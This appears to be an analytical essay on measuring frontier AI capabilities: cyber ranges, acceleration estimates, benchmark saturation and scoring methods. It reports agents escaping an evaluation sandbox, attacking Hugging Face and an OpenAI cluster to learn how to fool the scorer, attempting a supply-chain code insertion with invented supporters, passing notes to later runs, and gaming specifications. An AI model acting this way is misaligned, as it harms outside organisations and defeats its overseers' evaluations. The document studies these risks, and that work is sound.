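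Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, saying that on average the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, since staff answered with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The calculation shows that a twelvefold gain in personal speed and a doubling in the pace of progress could both be true, but it depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If labour mattered more than experiments, a much smaller gain in labour would be enough to double the pace of progress.

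The figures apply mainly to tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far they carry over to more complex work, but also that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, its reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they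 covered.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because a description of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to competitors and might speed up the AI race. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, as METR put it, "much more than would be ideal".

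Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark or dispute its scoring, but the most useful data for judging a threshold on the pace of progress belong to the company being assessed. METR's access was therefore a real improvement on a staff survey, because people outside the company saw the data and kept control of their conclusions. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't test the interpretations METR chose.

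### When low risk depends on limited ability

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

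On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR's best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

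A misaligned model could cause a catastrophe only if it were capable of doing so, had a motive to try, and got past the safeguards. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is capable, a 20% chance that it would try if it were, and a 30% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.12%. Suppose the next model succeeds at every task in the capability tests, so the developer can say only that there is an even chance that it is capable of causing a catastrophe. With the same training and safeguards, the risk rises to 3%, 25 times higher.

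If a developer considers a model low-risk mainly because its abilities are limited, it loses most of its case for safety when a test stops measuring ability too early. Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The same report lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Neither would change the score on a test that the previous model had already passed in full.

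## Behaviour larger than the task being scored

Most capability tests give one agent one task with a clear end and score only the answer it submits, so they miss anything the agent does outside the task. People who use the same model can run a thousand copies together, leave them working for a week, and let each copy read the notes that earlier ones left. Under these conditions, a model that is only slightly better at each task might be able to do something quite new, and its test scores wouldn't show it.

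Scores on separate tasks can also overstate how dangerous a model is. Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well at single jobs, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those jobs in order or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. The opposite seems true for the models it describes, since a model that can do every part of an attack but can't join the parts is less dangerous than its scores suggest. An evaluator has to test a model on a whole attack to find out whether it can join them.

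### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has built two cyber ranges for this purpose. The Last Ones is a company network of about twenty machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps in sequence. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the scoring groups these steps into nine milestones and gives credit for each, so a run that stalls halfway still earns partial credit. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

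For a year and a half, models got further into The Last Ones without finishing it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models at a budget of 10 million tokens. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by as much as 59%. The best single run reached step 22.

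Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview saved during development, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

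The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower for the first time, in 3 of 10 attempts. The best models of early 2026 had averaged fewer than 1.5 of its seven steps. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint had also failed, but it got stuck in the ordinary network and never properly reached the industrial part, so its failure was poor evidence about its ability with industrial systems.

Ten attempts are too few to establish how much better the later checkpoint was. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate on The Last Ones, a gap of three or more completions would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the improvement was real. AISI concludes that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release, so an evaluation of one checkpoint may be out of date for the next.

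By August, finishing The Last Ones was no longer rare. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI reported that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The highest completion rates were 6 in 10 and 7 in 10. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts.

Nobody defends either network, and agents aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once given access. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that agents on other simulated networks missed hidden ways in, fell for decoys and got different results from one run to the next, and concluded that they were not yet reliable attackers from start to finish. Models have improved since. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged a 59% success rate on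 CyScenarioBench's multi-stage attacks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How steady gains become a sudden one

A long attack can go from almost impossible to fairly likely with only a small improvement at each step. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then *p*³², which is about 3% when *p* is 90%, 19% at 95%, and 52% at 98%. Going from 95% to 98% therefore raises the chance of finishing more than going from 90% to 95%.

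The same assumptions link the average number of steps completed to the completion rate. An attempt completes step *k* with probability *p*^*k*, so the average number of steps completed is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³². Each model's average on The Last Ones therefore implies a value of *p*, and the model's expected completion rate is *p*³².

| Model | Average steps | Completion rate if all steps were alike | Actual completions |
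|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, August | 28.5 | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best |

Every model finished less often than the formula predicts. Any one of these gaps could be luck, but they all go the same way, probably because the later steps are slower and more difficult. The early run that reached step 22 had completed more than two-thirds of the steps, but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then thought an expert would need for the whole attack (it now estimates 20).

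Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps hides a similar split. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, hardly further than Opus 4.6 usually got. Most of the gain came from the few runs that got through the hard part.

The steps aren't independent either. An agent that fails at a step can try again while it has tokens left, so its reliability at each step depends partly on its token budget. The number of steps also doesn't explain why a run stopped. AISI notes that a stalled agent may lack the hacking skill for one step, or may have lost track of a long plan.

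### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains like this are real or come from the scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then did far better.

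Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a sum with one wrong digit gets no marks, the same as a random guess. A model that gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time gets 6% of the answers right, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time gets 66%. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual improvement.

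Later work with finer scores mostly supports Schaeffer and colleagues. All-or-nothing scoring probably explains many sudden gains, but not all of them. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) sampled answers repeatedly until one was right, which made it possible to measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. It found steady improvement where the usual scores showed none, although on some tasks the improvement sped up as models grew. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, even with a continuous score, models stayed at chance level until their general ability to predict text passed a threshold.

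On The Last Ones, an evaluator who counted only completions would have recorded 0% for every model until April 2026, and then 30%. Counting steps would have shown progress since 2024 and that completion was getting closer. The step counts were less useful for predicting when a model would finish. At 10 million tokens, models gained eight steps in eighteen months. At 100 million tokens, the best average then rose by six steps in two months.

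Danger can jump even when a finer score rises gradually. An attacker who wants the contents of a database gets nothing from a run that stops one step short, however many milestones the run passed. Partial credit can even make a model look more dangerous than it is. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It didn't reach the most serious stage, taking control of the target, on any of the tasks. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20.

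How much a partial attack matters also depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. A model that always reached step 22 would greatly help experienced criminals who could do the last ten steps themselves, but a beginner would still be stuck. It makes sense to report both steps reached, as a warning of what is coming, and completed attacks, as evidence of what a model can already do alone.

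### The July 2026 incident

Even a whole simulated attack is a bounded task that evaluators give to one agent at a time. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

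OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the safeguards it uses for its public products.

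ExploitGym measured none of this. It checks whether an agent has retrieved the right string from a program, and OpenAI reports that none of the agents' extra work improved their scores. Many already had the right string by a shortcut, but held it back because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. METR understands that they could have submitted it and passed. The score would then have counted unsolved tasks as solved and left out a real intrusion into another company's systems.

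METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research employee who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary that learning about the scorer was the most common motive in the agents' reasoning. Other motives included finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining resources for the group.

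This evidence is decent but not conclusive. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, far more than three people could read, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of why it acts. But the messages between the agents in the transcripts, and the way those agents divided up the work, point to the same motive.

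METR thinks the agents, working as a group, reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. One agent directed hundreds of others, and some gave up any chance of passing their own task to run experiments for the rest. A scorer would have recorded those runs as failures, even though they made the group more capable. METR is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since agents also got in each other's way. It saw no sign that by 13 July they had found a general way to fool the scorer.

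A test of single agents could easily have missed all this. Suppose one agent in a thousand finds a way to contact the others. An evaluator who runs five agents has a 0.5% chance of seeing this. Among ten thousand agents, at least one will almost certainly find a way, and the rest then only have to notice it. Agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes one that recognised in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents refused to take part, but of the 533 active on the board as the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined.

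The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. The tasks also contributed to the behaviour. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. An evaluator who adds very hard tasks to avoid saturation will probably include some that can't be done, and a persistent agent may then look for a way around them.

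### When later runs build on earlier ones

AISI had its own incident later the same month, while comparing two cyber ranges with internet access deliberately on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

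One agent also left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Evaluators normally treat repeated runs as separate trials, as in the file-server example. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but if some of those runs built on an earlier one, an agent with nothing to find would act outside the test less often. The possible harm is greater, though, because each agent can continue where another stopped.

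More capable models don't necessarily go outside their task more often. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes broke the rules or went beyond the task's scope, and how often they did so showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks how a developer trains a model matters more. It adds that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the consequences could grow, because a more capable model can do more damage and may be harder to catch. The monitor AISI used to count these attempts could miss some, so the true rates may be higher.

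### Sixty hours on the HAWK signature scheme

The clearest example of a project far beyond normal test budgets took place outside any scored evaluation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a much faster way to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes are used to prove that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

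For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and no deployed system used HAWK. But to regain the intended security, HAWK would need keys twice as long, which would remove much of its appeal.

The project cost as much as about 1,200 full-length attempts at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6. Several agents worked on it at once, and two of them looked into the idea behind the attack. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other made it work, and they exchanged messages until both agreed. If the evaluator had run only the agent that gave up, the result would have been a failure.

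A second project shows how misleading a short test could have been. Anthropic asked Claude to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first Claude wouldn't try, saying that no improvement was possible. A researcher pushed it to look for new ideas, and within about a week it had written a billion tokens and found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Unlike in MirrorCode, where a finished program exists from the start, nobody knew beforehand whether a better attack existed.

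These results may owe more to persistence than to a new kind of insight. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside cryptographer's commentary, points out that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended tools specialists already knew. The commentary calls this especially concerning because AI is well suited to extending known tools. The results on The Last Ones also fit this explanation, since the difficulty there was largely in completing a long series of steps.

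Two successes don't show how often such projects succeed. Anthropic published its strongest attacks but not the number of similar projects that found nothing. The HAWK work also wasn't fully autonomous. The researcher, who wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography, advised the agents on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

Scoring projects like these may be harder than running them. Anyone can check the HAWK attack, because it runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that the scheme's designers had published as a challenge. The AES attack would need an impossible amount of data, so it can't be checked by running it. Claude found it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was right.

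## How to build tests that outlast the next model

Few evaluators can give every new model a $100,000 research project, so most will keep using suites of fixed tasks. They can estimate in advance how long a suite will stay useful.

### The lifetime of a suite

Suppose a suite has plenty of tasks *k* times as long as the best model's 50% time horizon, and none longer. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months, so it reaches the longest tasks after

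lifetime = *d* × log₂ *k* months

At the doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's TH2 tasks, a suite whose longest tasks are four times the best model's horizon lasts about 7 months. By then the best model passes half of the longest tasks, and estimates for later models depend more and more on the assumed curve. To last two years, the suite's longest tasks would have to be about 100 times the horizon. If the horizon starts at 16 hours, that means tasks of 1,600 hours, or most of a working year.

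The answer is very sensitive to the doubling time, *d*. At METR's original estimate of seven months, tasks 11 times the horizon would last two years. The formula also assumes steady growth. A model four times above the trend uses up two doublings at once, so a suite that has to last two years despite such a jump needs tasks 400 times the horizon.

Timing people on the tasks takes up part of a test's lifetime. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time, and assumes that one person works on the longest task for 160 hours a month.

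| Longest tasks, relative to horizon | Length | Lifetime, in months | Months to time one person | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 64 hours | 7.2 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| 16 times | 256 hours | 14.4 | 1.6 | 12.8 |
| 50 times | 800 hours | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.3 |
| 100 times | 1,600 hours | 23.9 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

For a task of *T* hours, the time left in months is *d* × log₂(*T*/16) − *T*/160. This is largest at *T* = 160*d*/ln 2, or about 830 hours. Beyond that length, the extra months spent timing a longer task exceed the months it adds to the suite's lifetime. On these assumptions, a suite whose longest tasks have measured times can be useful for at most about 15 months. Evaluators can avoid this limit by estimating the times, as METR did for most of TH2, but errors that grow with task length would then distort the trend.

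The lengths of the other tasks matter too. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, explains that questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely within a narrow range, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range with more noise. Suppose all sixty tasks are at today's horizon. Under the item response formula from earlier sections, with the same slope of 0.6, the 95% interval for a model at that horizon runs from a little over half the true value to 1.8 times it. For a model two years later, it runs from a ninth of the true value to nine times it. If the evaluator instead spreads the sixty tasks evenly on a logarithmic scale from 16 to 1,600 hours, the interval at both dates runs from a bit under half the true value to 2.3 times it, so the estimate is slightly less precise today but still usable in two years.

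It is expensive, though. Those sixty tasks average about 340 hours each, so one human attempt at each would take over 20,000 hours. That would cost about $1 million at $50 an hour, which Lee gives as METR's minimum. Recording three successful completions per task would cost about $6 million if half the attempts failed. Running models on the longest tasks is also expensive. One attempt at a 1,600-hour task would cost about $34,000, assuming a billion tokens per working week and the Opus 4.6 price that AISI reported. METR says its limited capacity already delays some measurements and makes it skip some releases.

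### Joining many tests on one scale

Another approach is to keep replacing old tests with harder ones and put them all on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, their scores on test 2 link tests 1 and 3. With enough such overlaps, Epoch AI can compare models released years apart, even if no single test suits both.

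Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model *m* on a benchmark *b*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI estimates all three together, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has a capability of 150. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

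A steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI separates similar models well, but Epoch AI expects it to saturate quickly. Raising a score from 50%, where the benchmark is most informative, to 90% takes about 10 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 27 on WeirdML. If the best models gained 20 points a year, that would take about six months on ARC-AGI and sixteen on WeirdML.

The index has no longest task, but it still needs some benchmarks that the best models can't yet master. On WeirdML, for example, one or two lucky answers could raise a score from 98% to 99%, which corresponds to about 9 points on the index, nearly half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Epoch AI partly guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model that jumped past nearly every benchmark would therefore get no index value, which is better than a falsely precise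 one but would leave evaluators without an estimate for the model that mattered most.

METR's composite index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues presented in November, has the same problem. If a model is above every test in the index, no method of combining its scores can show how far above them it is.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)*, the paper behind the ECI, proposes using the scale to detect sudden accelerations in capability. That requires a point to represent the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as one from 150 to 160. The index can still rank models, but this objection weakens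 claims about the size of a jump, such as METR's estimates of acceleration at Anthropic, which varied widely with METR's assumptions about difficulty.

A single scale can also average away a jump in one skill. If a new model is much better at hacking but no better at mathematics or science, its overall index may barely move. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Epoch AI itself publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. A separate cyber index would be more useful to a safety evaluator than a general one, but it would need several unsaturated cyber benchmarks.

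A high index score also doesn't show that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### Comparing two models on one fixed task

Evaluators can also measure how much faster people work with a new model than with an old one. METR's earlier trials allowed AI on some of a developer's tasks and banned it on others, but developers became reluctant to include certain tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One told METR (2026) that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Such trials leave out the work on which AI helps most, so they understate its effect.

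METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, avoids this by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. The task was to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

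The task has no pass mark, like the speedrun METR used to test Claude Mythos 5.2. It also doesn't need a human baseline without AI, which is useful now that few programmers want to do long jobs unaided. If a later model let people match the old result in ten minutes, METR could use Fable 5 as the new reference and multiply the ratios. But the errors would multiply too, and the chain of ratios would never measure how much the first model helped compared with no AI.

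A pilot like this can show that the design works and detect a large effect, but it can't measure the effect precisely. Suppose ten people use each model, and the spread between individuals is typically a factor of two. A measured speed-up of 1.8 would then have a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 3.3. Narrowing that interval to between 1.5 and 2.2 for just one task would take about 110 people per model and 1,760 hours of work in total.

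The ratio also applies only to the level that Opus 4.6 users reached. If their progress had nearly stopped by hour eight, they might have needed thirty hours to match Fable 5's final result, or never have matched it. Counting only active human time is reasonable for measuring labour saved, but it leaves out the cost of the AI's own work. Speeding up a script is also a well-defined task with an obvious score, so the result is little evidence of whether Fable 5 helps people choose a research direction.

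### What correct solutions reveal

Two models may pass the same task even though one goes straight to the flaw and the other finds it by luck after trying forty commands. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation (2026)*, an October paper by researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, investigates whether transcripts, the full records of what models did, can show which of them would do better on harder tasks.

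The researchers recreated saturation with past data. They grouped models by half-year of release and treated a task as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. For each new model, they used only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated tasks, so differences in score could not inform the prediction. They then predicted the model's ability on harder tasks and compared this with its ability on those tasks as measured by item response theory.

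The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model judges which of two transcripts shows more ability. The researchers used older models of known ability to convert these judgements into ability estimates. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. In the simplest item response formula, if the true success rate were 50%, a typical error would give a prediction of 38% or 62% with pairwise judging, and 24% or 76% with the baseline.

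That baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assigns every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, as if AI had made no progress. An evaluator who extended the trend would probably do better, so the advantage over current practice is likely smaller than 5.3 times. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of transcripts or asking a judge to score each transcript on its own, were not significantly better than the baseline overall.

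Pairwise judging worked best on coding and cyber tasks, the only two of the four fields where its advantage was statistically significant. That is encouraging because many safety tests are in those fields. The method's error also didn't grow as new models moved further beyond the best older one. But it failed badly in early 2025 for the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It rated five of them 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on mathematics, so a model that could solve half of a set of hard problems would have looked able to solve only 5% to 11%.

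The method seems to work when a new model is much better in a familiar way, but much less well when the model works differently. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts only halved the error. An evaluator can't tell in advance which kind of model is coming, so the method is more useful for finding evidence of a jump than for ruling one out.

Hiding the model's reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cyber and science, and outside evaluators often can't see the reasoning of closed models. Even with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six closed models tested on coding, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with full transcripts should be able to do better, and would need no new tasks, only the records of tests it had already run.

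### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

None of these methods helps much if the token budget runs out before a model shows its ability. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it plans to set by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. A low score would then be better evidence of low ability, because the evaluator would have shown that the budget wasn't the obstacle.

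Doubling the token budget until performance stops rising can mislead an evaluator if the suite has gaps in task length. Suppose its tasks take people 1, 2, 4 or 32 hours, and a model able to solve them all needs a million tokens per hour of human work. The model solves longer tasks as the budget rises to 4 million tokens, shows no improvement at 8 or 16 million, then solves the 32-hour tasks at 32 million. The evaluator would stop at 8 million and not find out that the model can solve the longest tasks. An even spread of task lengths avoids this. The evaluator also has to repeat the check for every new model, since the budget at which performance levels off has grown over time.

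AISI is also developing ways to forecast performance at high token budgets from runs with smaller budgets. The simplest method plots scores against token budget on a logarithmic scale and extends a straight line. It would predict that a model scoring 30% with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million would score 54% with 100 million. This could be too high, because *When Agents Slow Down* found that agents' gains slow down in very long runs. It could also be far too low. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a forecast based on completions at 10 million would have been zero for every model. Forecasting from the number of steps completed avoids this problem, but the later steps were also harder.

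To check the forecast, an evaluator could run every task with a small token budget and a random few with the full budget. At AISI's prices for Opus 4.6, one attempt at each of sixty tasks costs about $5,100 with 100 million tokens per attempt. Running all sixty with 10 million and repeating six with 100 million costs about $1,020. Six tasks would reveal only a large error in the forecast, which is the kind a jump in capability would cause.

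Stopping runs that look hopeless also saves money. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, nearly all the failed runs ended with the model submitting the same answer repeatedly. But a rule for spotting hopeless runs has to be based on runs by existing models, and a stronger model may recover where they didn't. Letting a random sample of the flagged runs continue would show how often the rule is wrong.

### Problems nobody has solved

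Tests built on unsolved problems have no answer key that a model could have memorised and no human score to act as a ceiling, but models often score zero on them. On the 68 problems of FrontierMath Erdős, a model with a 1% chance of solving each one has about an even chance of solving none, and a model with a 2% chance still solves none a quarter of the time. From a score of zero, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that a model's average chance per problem is below 4.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both scored zero, so their chances of solving such problems could still differ by a fairly large amount.

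Once models start to succeed, the supply of unsolved problems can run down quickly. Seventeen of the 68 had solutions within about three months. Later models may see those solutions in training, so a new success on one of them means less. Evaluators also don't know how hard the remaining problems are, or whether all of them are solvable at all, so they are a poor way to measure how much a model has improved. A single solution can still prove that a model has done something no person had managed.

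Improvement shows up more often in scores when a model is asked to beat a record. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tried to shorten the training of a small image classifier. The network had to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images, on one graphics chip. Every second saved counts, even if the model doesn't set a record. People had put some effort into the existing record but left room for improvement. That room shrinks with each new record, so saving another second may become much harder for later models.

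Fable 5 came out ahead both at the speedrun and at specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. If there is no known answer to compare a record-breaking score with, the score could reflect a real discovery or a way around the rules, so someone has to examine how the model got it.

Cybersecurity has its own unsolved problems, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Finding one is much closer to the real danger than retrieving a planted flag. It also gives the evaluator a working attack on that software. The evaluator has to keep the attack secret until the software's makers have fixed the flaw, and then needs a new problem.
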